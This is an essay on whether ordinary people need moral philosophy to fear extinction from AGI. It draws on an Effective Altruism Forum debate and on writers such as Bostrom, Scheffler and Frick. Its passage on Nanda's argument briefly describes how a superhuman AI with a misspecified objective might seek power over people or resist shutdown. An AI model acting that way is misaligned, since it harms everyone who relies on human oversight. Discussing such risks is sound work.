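# Does Public Concern About AGI Risk Need Philosophical Argument?

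## The claim that ordinary people need no theory to fear AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A system that could draft a contract, find the fault in a program and plan a drug trial, each about as well as a competent professional, would come close. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and some researchers, including some at those companies, think that AGI or its successors could escape human control and kill everyone.

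Writers on the subject use two terms for the danger, extinction risk and existential risk. Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies, for example from an engineered virus. Existential risk also includes a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone under it lived to old age. People often say "existential risk" when they mean extinction. This usually does little harm, but a parent afraid for her children will much more readily fear their deaths than the loss of what humanity might have become by the year 30,000.

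Much of the organised effort to reduce these risks developed in or near effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where effort does the most good, and who count everyone's good equally. An effective altruist with $5,000 to give might compare charities by deaths prevented per dollar and buy mosquito nets for strangers abroad. Many in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then. A longtermist might choose to slightly reduce the chance of extinction rather than cure a disease that kills thousands now, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

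Given that history, an outsider might think that worry about AGI depends on fairly exotic philosophy. Others think the philosophy is irrelevant. Both views appeared in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in spring 2025.

### The exchange under the 80,000 Hours announcement

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact. On 20 March 2025 it announced on the forum that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, explained that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, that the risks were significant, and that people had done fairly little so far to reduce them. The organisation had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, so the change was mainly that it would cut back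 its other work. It would do little or no research on careers in unrelated fields and would rarely publish new material on them, though the old articles would stay online. It described its aim as "cause-impartial", meaning that it wanted to do the most good for others over the long term, whichever problem that involved.

Commenting on the 80,000 Hours post, zdgroff was disappointed, despite working on AI full-time and being mostly persuaded of strong longtermism. zdgroff argued that a central EA organisation should not commit entirely to one cause while so much about the top cause remained uncertain. One reason was that, for altruists choosing among causes, prioritising existential risk seems to require longtermism, possibly in a "fanatical" form. Philosophers call a view fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of an enormous good outweigh a near-certain moderate one. Someone with such a view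 would give up the sure rescue of a thousand people for a one-in-a-billion chance of securing a hundred trillion future lives. zdgroff wanted the movement to keep some weight on causes that do not depend on such bets, such as factory farming.

One reply was "No it doesn't!", with a link to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander suggested telling non-philosophers that they and everyone they know might die. He argued that they would see the problem without having to accept anything controversial, and the conversation could then turn to whether the danger is real, the question that most needs clearing up. zdgroff accepted nearly all of this but replied that Alexander was writing about rhetoric. Longtermism makes a poor opening line, but that doesn't settle what an impartial altruist should choose when AGI competes with animal welfare and global health. zdgroff also granted that nobody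 needs longtermism to think existential-risk work is a better use of money than marginal public spending.

Greg Colbourn objected to the words "longtermist" and "fanatical". He wrote that neither describes trying to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence from killing you and everyone else on the planet in the near future. He argued that the effort need not even be altruistic, since self-preservation is reason enough. He added that many people outside EA already cared a great deal about the issue.

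Another commenter endorsed Colbourn and went further, writing that "ordinary folks" who think seriously about AGI don't need consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to the value of their outcomes. They also don't need longtermism, EA thinking, or the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning that many people in and around the EA movement have read. In the commenter's view, they need only "come to understand" that AGI could kill their children and everybody they love, and could wreck what they and their ancestors worked for.

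Most of what this commenter had in mind is what philosophers call partiality, which means giving special weight to one's own family, friends or community. A mother who pays for her son's operation when the same money would save two strangers acts partially, and most people think she does right. The remark about ancestors is a little different, since it concerns a shared inheritance and not any living person. The version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on the 80,000 Hours website lists impartiality and scope sensitivity (caring more when more individuals are at stake) among the staff's core values. So the commenter shared the host organisation's conclusion but defended it with a kind of reason that 80,000 Hours tries to set aside when it picks its causes.

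In an 80,000 Hours thread, zdgroff asked whether, without longtermism, an additional dollar or hour does more good when spent on existential risk than on animals or global health. Colbourn replied that preventing extinction is valuable, which zdgroff had not denied. The reply fell to −4 votes. One reader who had downvoted it then explained that they agreed with it but thought it was off topic.

### Four claims that can come apart

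That reader seems right about what is wrong with the thread, and the complaint applies more strongly to the remark about ordinary people, which contains several claims.

 

The claim about motives is that people come to worry about AGI without using moral theory. The claim about justification is that ordinary reasons, such as love of one's children, are enough to make the worry reasonable. The claim about priority is that those reasons are also enough to rank AGI risk above other problems. The claim about understanding is that people who worry grasp how advanced AI could cause the harm. The commenter asserted the claim about motives outright. The phrase "come to understand" also implies the claim about understanding and much of the claim about justification, since people can understand that AGI could kill their children only if it really could. The commenter never mentioned priority, but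 posted the remark in an argument over where a careers charity should put its effort, so readers could easily take it as an answer to that question.

A worry that comes from love, without any moral theory, can still be unreasonable. For example, a father might refuse a safe vaccine for his daughter because of a rumour that it causes infertility. People can also reach a worry through theory when they had sufficient reason for it already. A student might first take AGI seriously in a seminar on the ethics of future generations, even if affection for her brother would have been reason enough.

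Researchers can study why people worry about AGI by asking them to explain in their own words, before showing them a list of answers. They can also give different arguments to different groups and see which arguments change minds. People don't reliably know their own reasons, so where the two methods disagree, the experiments probably deserve more weight.

Whether ordinary people need theory to fear AGI depends on what counts as "theory". Someone who thinks eight billion deaths are worse than one billion is comparing outcomes by their size, much as a consequentialist would, though they may never have heard of consequentialism. If tacit principles like this count, hardly anybody worries without theory, and the claim is false. The claim is true of nearly everyone, but uninformative, if theory includes only doctrines that people can name. A version between these two is more worth testing, namely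 that the worry doesn't depend on any principle that most people would have to be argued into, such as the principle that people who may live a million years from now matter as much as people alive today.

Even on that version, the commenter's story about children could be wrong. A woman might worry about AGI because she expects to lose her job, or because a politician she trusts told her to worry. She has used no philosophy, but she also hasn't looked at the technology and seen a threat to her family. The commenter's claim was also about people who "think seriously" about AGI, so finding indifference in a random sample would not refute it. A better test is whether people become more worried after hearing the arguments on both sides.

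No survey can show that a worry is reasonable. That takes an argument about which moral premises the worry needs, and evidence about how likely the harm is and when it might come. If AGI had a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing a man's children, his love for them would not make it sensible to dread AGI. Timing matters too. Colbourn wrote of death "in the near future", and if the danger were two centuries away, self-preservation and love of living children would no longer be reasons to worry. 80,000 Hours has moved its dates slightly later, but not by enough to change a parent's reasons. Its page had "AGI by 2030" until January 2026 and now has "within the next decade". Its staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but they put neither probability above one half.

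Some think that this need for numbers means people need theory after all. The blogger Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people risk one another's lives whenever they drive to work, or talk to someone and pass on the flu. Showing that an activity might kill others therefore does not settle the argument, and once people argue over which numbers to believe, he thinks, they have "acceded to consequentialism".

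He is right that "It could kill my children" is also true of cars, and every moral view needs some account of when a risk is too high. But it does not follow that a parent who asks how likely AGI is to kill her children accepts consequentialism, the view that the value of outcomes settles what is right. She has accepted only the much weaker claim that outcomes matter, which almost every moral tradition accepts. A surgeon, for example, may hold that operating without consent is wrong however much good it would do, and still want to know the death rate before she asks the patient to agree.

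Another doubt is whether common sense is reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* accepts that people make ordinary decisions by common sense, without any particular moral theory, but warns that common sense is likely to do very badly at "grand and far-reaching plans for the universe". The warning is about plans for what humanity should do with its future. Fearing a threat to one's own life seems much more like an ordinary decision, so the warning does little to weaken the claim that people need no theory to justify that fear. It applies more to someone deciding where to put a career or a fortune.

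A woman may be right to fear AGI and still send her donations to a malaria charity. To rank the two causes, she needs to know what another dollar would achieve in each, and she needs a view on whose lives count and how much. In zdgroff's view, the second question requires longtermism. Opinion surveys can show which problems people put first, and politicians have good reason to care about that, but a popular ranking may be mistaken.

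Partiality also may not justify ranking AGI as the top concern. If love of family is a good reason to worry about AGI, it is an equally good reason to worry about the rent and a father's dementia, which are certain and already here. Whether AGI outranks them for someone depends on how likely she thinks the catastrophe is and whether anything she could do would make a difference.

How worried people are about AGI is poor evidence of how well they understand the risk. Someone may be alarmed because she pictures armed robots from a film, or believes that chatbots secretly resent their users. A specialist may be able to explain step by step how a system with a badly specified goal could come to resist being switched off, and still not be worried because he expects engineers to solve the problem. Researchers who want to measure understanding have to ask people how the harm would come about, or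 check what they know about the technology, and then see whether they are still worried after someone corrects their mistakes.

Failing such a test does not make a person unreasonable. Most people who fear radiation could not explain how it damages a cell, but they are right to fear it because they rely on physicists and doctors who can. Someone who relies on others in the same way when she worries about AGI may be equally reasonable, but her justification is only as good as their knowledge and her reasons for trusting them. The commenter, however, meant a danger that ordinary people see for themselves.

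## What the case for concern has to assume

The argument from self and family is short, and it can start with a mother of two who has heard about AGI and wonders whether to worry.

1. Advanced AI has a non-trivial chance of killing everyone now alive.
2. She cares about her own life and her family's.
3. People can do something that would lower that chance.
4. So she has a reason to want it done.

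None of the four lines is about future generations, and all four would be just as true if every couple had already decided to have no more children. She also doesn't need to think that a stranger's life matters as much as her son's, or that outcomes alone determine what is right.

The conclusion is weak, though, because it gives her a reason that other reasons may outweigh. A man with toothache has a reason to see a dentist, but he may need the money for rent. To conclude that she should leave her job to work on AI safety, or that governments should halt AI, she would need further premises about what those steps would sacrifice and what else the same effort could achieve. Moral theory, if it is needed at all, is probably needed for those premises.

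### How large the chance has to be

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the essay that came up in the forum thread, Alexander (2022) based the argument on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, so he aimed his warning at readers under about fifty. But the first premise also needs an estimate of how likely the technology is to kill them, which a forecast of its arrival does not provide.

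Nanda (2022) argued in *Post 45* that most of what effective altruists recommend in practice follows from two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%, with high uncertainty. Nanda works full-time on AI safety, yet he is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being summed over everyone), gives extra weight to people alive now, and does not really identify as a longtermist. He is only one person, but his example shows that someone can devote a career to this risk without holding the philosophy that outsiders associate with it.

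Nanda reaches 1% through a series of claims about technology. Evolution produced general intelligence in the human brain under severe constraints, so engineers can plausibly produce it too, and nothing suggests that the human level is the limit. Specifying the right objective for an AI system is notoriously hard. A system that had superhuman abilities, made plans and understood how power works might have an incentive to seek power over people, whatever its objective. Nanda wrote that it was "by no means obvious" that this argument holds, and a reader can reject any step of it without having a view on ethics.

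According to the philosopher's essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, people who dismiss the risk may either be confident that the chance is negligible, or accept that it isn't and think we should ignore it anyway. The essay's minimal argument starts from the premises that superintelligence is only a matter of time and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. One critic replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so any particular decade should get a very small probability. That would be a sensible starting point for someone who knew nothing about the decade, but we know a good deal about this one.

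People who accept the 1% but would ignore it disagree with those who are concerned about how to act on small chances, which is closer to a philosophical disagreement. Nanda pointed out that nobody would accept a bridge or an aeroplane with a 0.1% chance of failing. Someone can reject that risk without believing that people should always maximise expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He also allowed that people can reasonably disagree about whether to put large resources into preventing a disaster that might never have happened anyway.

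The first premise could be weaker and still support concern. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would very probably kill someone in the mother's family, and she would have nearly as much reason to fear it as extinction. Nanda noted that literal extinction is a high bar, since it would have to include Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines. A longtermist cares a great deal whether those people survive to rebuild. Nanda said he cares much less, and someone thinking only of her children would hardly care at all.

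To illustrate what such a risk would mean for a household, suppose that AI has a 5% chance (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic) of killing everyone over the next 20 years, and that the risk is the same each year. The yearly risk *r* then satisfies (1 − *r*)²⁰ = 0.95, so *r* is about 0.26%. In a household of four, the expected number of deaths over the whole period is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. That average is a little misleading because the deaths would come together, with a 95% chance that AI kills nobody in the house and a 5% chance that it kills all four.

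The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the annual death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at 0.05–0.08%. On the illustrative figures, AI would be three to five times as likely to kill a healthy 22-year-old in a given year as all other causes combined. The ratio would be higher for a ten-year-old, because school-age children die at lower rates. Parents already insist on seat belts and swimming lessons to guard against much smaller dangers.

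The comparison depends heavily on the 5% figure. If the risk were 1% spread over fifty years, it would be about 0.02% a year, less than half the lowest figure for young adults. A careful parent would still think about a risk of that size, but it would no longer be far larger than the other risks they consider.

### Wanting it done and doing it

The third premise, that people can do something, is true in different senses for a government and for a mother of two. Suppose that by retraining and working on AI safety for the rest of her career she could reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. Alexander valued that reduction at 7,000 lives, roughly the world's population at the time divided by a million. Nearly all of those lives belong to strangers. Her own risk of death and each of her children's would fall by one in a million. Few people would change careers for so small a reduction,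 however much they love their children.

Colbourn's remark in the forum thread that self-preservation is reason enough needs a qualification. Self-preservation is enough to make people want the risk lowered and do easy things about it, such as voting for a candidate who promises to lower it, but it is rarely enough to justify a large personal sacrifice. People who make one also need some concern for strangers, though it can be the ordinary kind that moves someone to become a firefighter.

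A government's calculation is different because it acts for millions of people who each gain a little. In a joint paper, the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use would justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments now do, without any appeal to longtermism.

That kind of analysis relies on the value of a statistical life, which officials work out from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and officials would use that amount as the value.

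A second illustration also uses assumed inputs: a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States, and a value of $10 million per statistical life, a round number of the same order as the ones US agencies have used. If a programme cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent 340 million × 0.001 = 340,000 expected deaths in that country. At $10 million each, the benefit would be $3.4 trillion, not counting foreigners or anyone not yet born.

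That comes to $10,000 per resident for a one-in-a-thousand cut in the risk of death. Many households could not pay that much, and the figure depends on how rich the country is. The method also fails for large risks. Applied to certain extinction, it would give $3.4 quadrillion, which is more than any population could pay and over a hundred times what the United States produces in a year.

The weakest input, though, is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, because nobody has measured how much any programme reduces the chance of extinction from AI. A government can therefore accept the whole argument from self and family and still not know which programmes to fund. If the true effect were a hundredth of the assumed one, the benefit would be $34 billion, which would still justify a lot of research and inspection but might not justify shutting down an industry. If a programme made things worse,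 for example by pushing AI work into secret military projects, the benefit would be negative.

### Whether AGI should come first

In the forum thread, zdgroff pointed out that a programme whose benefits exceed its costs may still not be the best choice among good causes, because another might do more with the same money. A second commenter agreed that ranking existential risk first among EA causes probably requires "longtermism or something like it". This commenter thought work against factory farming was much more cost-effective in the near term, and that the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell probably were too.

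Alexander made up a case to show how the two outlooks could diverge. Someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would take the chance of preventing the war. Alexander thought such ties almost never come up in practice, and that he had needed to rig the numbers to get one.

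Alexander also estimated that saving 7,000 lives through GiveWell-style charities would cost about $30 million, or roughly $4,300 a life. So a donor who counts only people now alive should prefer work on preventing extinction if spending $30 million on it reduces the risk by more than one in a million. He was confident that it would, though he added that nobody can reliably calculate numbers that small.

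At his rate, a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points is worth $30 billion. Effective altruists have discussed what such a cut would cost, and some of their guesses are higher than that and some lower. One assumed $100 billion, which comes to about $14,000 a life, more than three times the charities' cost. Another thought it would cost under $10 billion, or less than about $1,400 a life, relying partly on a colleague who had thought about it for a few hours. A third expected the next $10 billion to achieve far more than later money, in which case the lower figure would be right for early spending and the higher one for later spending.

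With estimates this loose, a donor who counts only the living could reasonably choose either AGI or malaria. If the donor gives future people any weight, AGI fairly quickly becomes the better choice. Even at $100 billion, counting seven generations of eight billion people brings the cost below $1,800 a life. So "something like" longtermism could mean only caring about the next two centuries.

Animal welfare is a harder comparison, because a donor first has to decide how much a hen's suffering matters next to a human death, and factual research on AI can't settle that question. Nanda accepted that someone could agree with his 1% and still justifiably put factory farming or global poverty first, though he would disagree with them. He listed this as a caveat, but it undercuts his claim that the 1% is enough for most EA conclusions. People who agree on the probability can still choose different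 careers, sometimes because they hold different moral views about animals or the future.

Colbourn answered that work on AGI risk comes out ahead even without such views. He suggested that funding efforts to pause AI development might cost no more than a few billion dollars per year of extra time, or perhaps $1 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health. He thought a pause was therefore orders of magnitude more cost-effective than the alternatives. The figure comes from dividing a few billion dollars by the eight billion years of life gained when eight billion people live one more year, which gives around a dollar or less.

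But the division is valid only if the money is certain to produce the pause and everyone would otherwise have died at the start of it. Suppose $4 billion has a 1% chance of bringing about a one-year pause, and there is a 5% chance that everyone would have died without it. The expected gain is then 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.05, or 4 million years of life, at $1,000 each. A charity that spends $4,300 to save a child with sixty years to live pays about $70 per year of life. The percentages here are invented, and a pause that also made the eventual AI safer would save many more years than this calculation counts. Colbourn may be right, but he did not estimate how likely the money was to secure a pause or how much safer a pause would make anyone, and his conclusion depends on both.

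The dispute about priority matters little to the mother of two if she is really moved by love of her family. She never ranked her children against hens or against children in Malawi. The dispute is a problem for people who want to be impartial, and the argument from self and family isn't meant to cover them.

### When self-interest favours speed

Her love for her family may also lead her to want AI sooner. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, warned of this problem in a comment on Alexander's essay. If advocates persuade people who are not longtermists that AI is hugely important, he wrote, some will notice how much they could personally gain from it and judge the risk to be small next to the benefits.

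Matthew Barnett has defended something close to that position on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that effective altruists who want to delay AI usually rely on the value of a vast future that extinction would destroy. Unlike an asteroid, he argued, AI systems that replaced humanity might build a flourishing civilisation of their own, in which case the main losers would be the humans alive at the time. Those people might also gain most from AI that cured ageing and disease, so some of them would die if it were delayed. He concluded that someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% has a self-interested reason to speed AI up, while someone who puts it above about 50% has reason to slow it down.

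His critics objected that nobody knows whether such AIs would have lives of any value, or would care about anything that humans care about. This is a good objection to his claim about civilisation, but it doesn't affect his point about the interests of the living. That point has the same premises as the mother's argument, plus the premise that AI might save her.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it, and he rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so forgoing AI is not safe either.

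Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, the average that Bostrom assumes. If AI goes well, she gains *L* more years. If it goes badly, with probability *p*, she dies at once. The gamble gives her an expected (1 − *p*)(40 + *L*) years, which is more than 40 whenever *p* is below *L*/(40 + *L*). If AI would add ten years, the gamble raises her expected years at any risk below 10/50, or 20%. If AI would also improve her quality of life, the acceptable risk is higher still, because the life she could lose is worth less by comparison.

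| Years AI would add | Highest acceptable risk, life no better than now | Highest acceptable risk, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 60% |
| 20 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 1,360 | 97.1% | 98.6% |

The first row applies the formula to ten years, and the other two rows come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last row assumes medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Barnett's 15% corresponds to a gain of about seven years.

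At the 5% used for the household above, a little over two extra years would be enough. So a risk that would be the greatest threat to a young adult's life might also be worth taking for her own sake. Patients are often in this position. A man can rightly fear a bypass operation, agree to it, and still want the hospital to find a better surgeon. Anyone who would accept the gamble on AI likewise does better if *p* is lower. The mother's argument therefore still holds, since its conclusion was only that she has a reason to want the risk reduced. She can't infer from it that she should want AI stopped.

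She may also doubt the promised gain in years of life. The prediction that superintelligence would cure ageing is no better tested than the prediction that it would kill everyone. The average patient might gain little if the cures were expensive or slow to pass clinical trials, or if less powerful AI could have found them anyway. People also tend to value the next ten years of life more than ten years beginning in the year 3000. Bostrom agrees that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, though the formula treats that as an even bet. He adjusts for this reluctance in later versions of the model and gets somewhat longer waits.

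The formula also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and most people who want to slow AI down ask for something in between. Bostrom deals with this by letting the risk fall as safety research advances. In the simplest version of his timing model, if researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and a little over nine years when it starts at 50%. If they remove only a hundredth each year, the best choice in both cases is not to wait, because people would go on dying while the risk hardly fell. In more detailed versions, he often favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, once researchers have the real system to test.

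His short waits partly result from a simplification. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, he has them die at a constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, which is under 0.8% of the world's population. Real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than in his model. At a starting risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile in his model only if research is lowering the risk by almost two percentage points a year. With the real death rate, about half a point a year is enough. Much of the present population would still die during a delay of forty years.

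The acceptable risk also depends on age. A ten-year-old with 70 years ahead of her should accept a risk of at most 10/80, or 12.5%, to gain ten extra years. Her grandfather, with ten years left, could accept 50%. The girl also loses almost nothing by waiting, because she is very unlikely to die in the next decade. A parent who puts her children first therefore has reason to prefer a slower and safer course than she would choose for herself.

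Bostrom suggests that the net effect of concern for family "might" be "roughly a wash", because people's love for their children and grandchildren favours delay, while their love for their parents and grandparents favours speed. He is right that love of family can favour either. A woman whose father has Alzheimer's disease may badly want a cure. But he assumes that the two kinds of love carry about equal weight, and offers no data. Many grandparents would surely refuse to risk a grandchild's life for their own cure. If that is common, concern for family favours delay among the old as well as among parents.

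In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient chooses his own operation, but a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone. Häggström grants that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables. If people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would take in return for living to 1,000, he expects that most would think the question mad and would not name even 1%.

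Bostrom answered a similar complaint when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum. He wrote that the patient makes the final decision, but someone can still set out the trade-offs to help the patient decide. He added that he was working out what follows from counting only the interests of people who already exist, and was not claiming that this moral stance is correct. Other commenters said that even existing people want more than long and pleasant lives, and that many want the world to carry on after they die.

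A defender of speed can also appeal to consent, since nobody asked the dying whether they agree to wait. Whether this reply is fair depends on whether exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an old one. Most people think it is, and would condemn a doctor who tried an untested drug on a sleeping patient far more severely than one who was slow to develop a cure. A strict consequentialist would say that only the number of deaths matters. The parent who wants AI developers to wait for permission is therefore relying on a moral principle, but one she very likely held before she had heard of AGI.

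## Reasons to care whether humanity continues

Bostrom's calculations count years gained or lost, so they can't include the forum commenter's point about what people and their ancestors had worked for. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Those who think extinction would be worse than all those deaths must be concerned about something besides the deaths themselves, and he suggests it is that the dead would have no survivors.

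Longtermists often say that humanity's continuation matters because extinction would prevent good lives. Some philosophers give reasons that don't involve adding up anyone's welfare, and these are closer to the commenter's remark about ancestors.

### Scheffler's two thought experiments

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asked his audience to imagine that each of them would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their death.

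He expected most people to be dismayed by the asteroid. He thought few would shrug and say that they wouldn't be there to see it, and he doubted that many would weigh the joy it would end against the torture and misery to decide whether it was bad on balance. He inferred that people care about things other than their own experiences, that they want more than the best total outcome, and that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

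The dismay would probably change how they lived. A cancer researcher may work happily towards a cure that she expects to arrive, if at all, long after she is dead. If she learned about the asteroid, she might well stop. Scheffler accepts the explanation that her goal is now out of reach, but he is interested in the fact that everyone else's death would put her off when her own never did. He thinks many people would also lose their reasons for having children, reforming institutions or keeping up a tradition. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as before, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance.

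But the asteroid kills the people we love, so a father's horror at it might be entirely for his daughter. To remove that cause, Scheffler turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a normal lifespan, and humanity will end when the last generation dies. James imagined apathy so widespread that the British government opens pornography shops to keep up people's interest in sex. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, and he calls this assumption the "afterlife conjecture".

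He points out that everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and world leaders don't hold crisis meetings about it. In the infertile world, they die at the same ages, and the only difference is that nobody replaces them. He concludes that if people would find that catastrophic, then in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to them than their own survival.

A sceptic can explain the catastrophe by self-interest. The youngest people in the infertile world would grow old with no nurses to look after them and no farmers to feed them. Expecting that, they might do less for their own elders, who might do less for theirs, until everyone was worse off. Scheffler thought this objection had some merit, but asked what would happen if well-programmed robots could keep the last generation comfortable. He could not believe that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly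 as they now face their own deaths. His reply separates self-interest from concern for humanity's survival, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks they would not much mind humanity ending if the robots were good enough.

Scheffler's account of tradition fits the remark about ancestors. He describes traditions as practices that people maintain to preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime. A woman who sings in a cathedral choir founded in 1540 inherits a practice from earlier singers and maintains it for later ones. Her effort to pass it on would fail if humanity ended, so she has a reason to want humanity to continue even if she has no children. That reason extends well past anyone's grandchildren, but it concerns one choir or one nation. Scheffler admits that the infertility case doesn't remove such attachments, so some of the dismay he predicts may be about losing Wales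 or the Catholic Church rather than humanity.

Any remaining dismay must be about people who have no identities, and so can't be anyone's grandchildren in particular. Scheffler doesn't think this dismay extends forever into the future. In the film *Annie Hall*, young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe will break apart in billions of years, and audiences laugh. Scheffler suggests that, to keep their composure, people need humanity to last only for a "healthy and indefinitely long period" after they die. This is far less than longtermists hope for, but it would give someone a reason to dread an AI catastrophe two centuries away, which self-preservation could not.

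It also bears on Barnett's suggestion that AI systems might build a flourishing civilisation in humanity's place. Scheffler asked in a footnote whether it would help if a new species of person appeared just as humans died out. He thought this might be some consolation, depending on what the newcomers were like and how their history connected with ours, but doubted it would seem as good as our own survival.

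The philosopher Susan Wolf questioned whether the despair would be reasonable. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, she argued in her comments on the lectures that the news would unsettle people at first, but that in time they should "snap out of it" and go on making beautiful things and helping one another. Scheffler's lectures leave some room for this, because he separates the thesis that people's confidence in their activities depends on expecting humanity to continue from the thesis that this confidence is justified only if humanity does continue. His conjecture directly supports only the first. He thinks the despairing cancer researcher would be right that her work had lost its value, but he is less sure about a historian. Wolf may be right about the historian, but that would not refute the claim about motives, since an attachment can motivate people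 even if they would be wise to get over it.

### Final value, parental duty and contract

Johann Frick starts from the worth of humanity itself, whereas Scheffler starts from how the living would feel. Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) compares two reasons for sustaining humanity. One is that there should be as many happy lives as possible. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response to such value is to keep humanity going.

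Someone who loves Venice wants it to survive, but wouldn't think forty copies of it would make the world forty times better. Someone who values humanity for its own sake can likewise want it to continue without wanting it to be as large as possible. She can also accept what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the thought that creating an extra happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Most people seem to think this way about a couple who decide against a third child.

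The philosopher John Broome has objected that neutrality of this sort is "greedy" because it can cancel out harm. Suppose that a world with extra people is neither better nor worse than one without them because the two can't be ranked precisely. A policy that hurts the living and also adds people may then be no worse than doing nothing. Frick discusses this objection, which is serious for anyone trying to rank populations, but humanity could have final value however that dispute ends.

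Frick's reason extends to all future generations, and people without children have it as much as anyone. It also gives us much more reason to fear a disaster that kills everybody than one that kills nine people in ten, though the mother of two would find them about equally frightening. It is less clear what has to survive. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes that Frick raised this question at the end of his article but did not answer it. She doubts that most people, when pressed, take "humanity" to mean simply all the humans now living. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body, which exists independently of its members.

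Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of whichever generations are the last. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic choice. His view gives someone alive today little reason to care whether humanity still exists in the year 30,000. But if AGI is a danger within decades, today's generations might be the last, and they would have the reasons he describes.

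Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the dangers of technology, called the relation of parent to child the archetype of responsibility in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). A newborn cannot bargain or promise repayment, but its helplessness is enough to oblige whoever can care for it. Future people can't bargain either, and modern technology has put them in our power. Jonas therefore rewrote Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles that everyone could follow. His version requires the effects of our actions to be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", in the translation that Transnational's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023) quotes.

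"Permanence" extends far beyond grandchildren, to people who do not exist yet, whereas a newborn already exists. A father who neglects his baby has failed somebody, but if no more babies are born, it is hard to say whom anyone has failed. Parental care is a good model for duties to people who will be born anyway, such as the duty not to leave them a poisoned river, but it does not show that anyone has to be born. Jonas saw this difficulty and gave a metaphysical answer: living things, by striving to stay alive, show that existence is better than non-existence, and therefore there ought to be human beings. Most parents would immediately recognise what he wrote about the newborn, but they would need an argument to accept the rest.

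Jonas also held that a person may gamble with his own life but not with the existence of humanity. If he was right, then whatever the odds, Bostrom's heart patient is a poor guide to whether anyone should launch superintelligence.

Finneron-Burns gives the future the smallest role of the four. As a contractualist, she holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because an objection to a principle has to be somebody's, and people who never exist cannot object.

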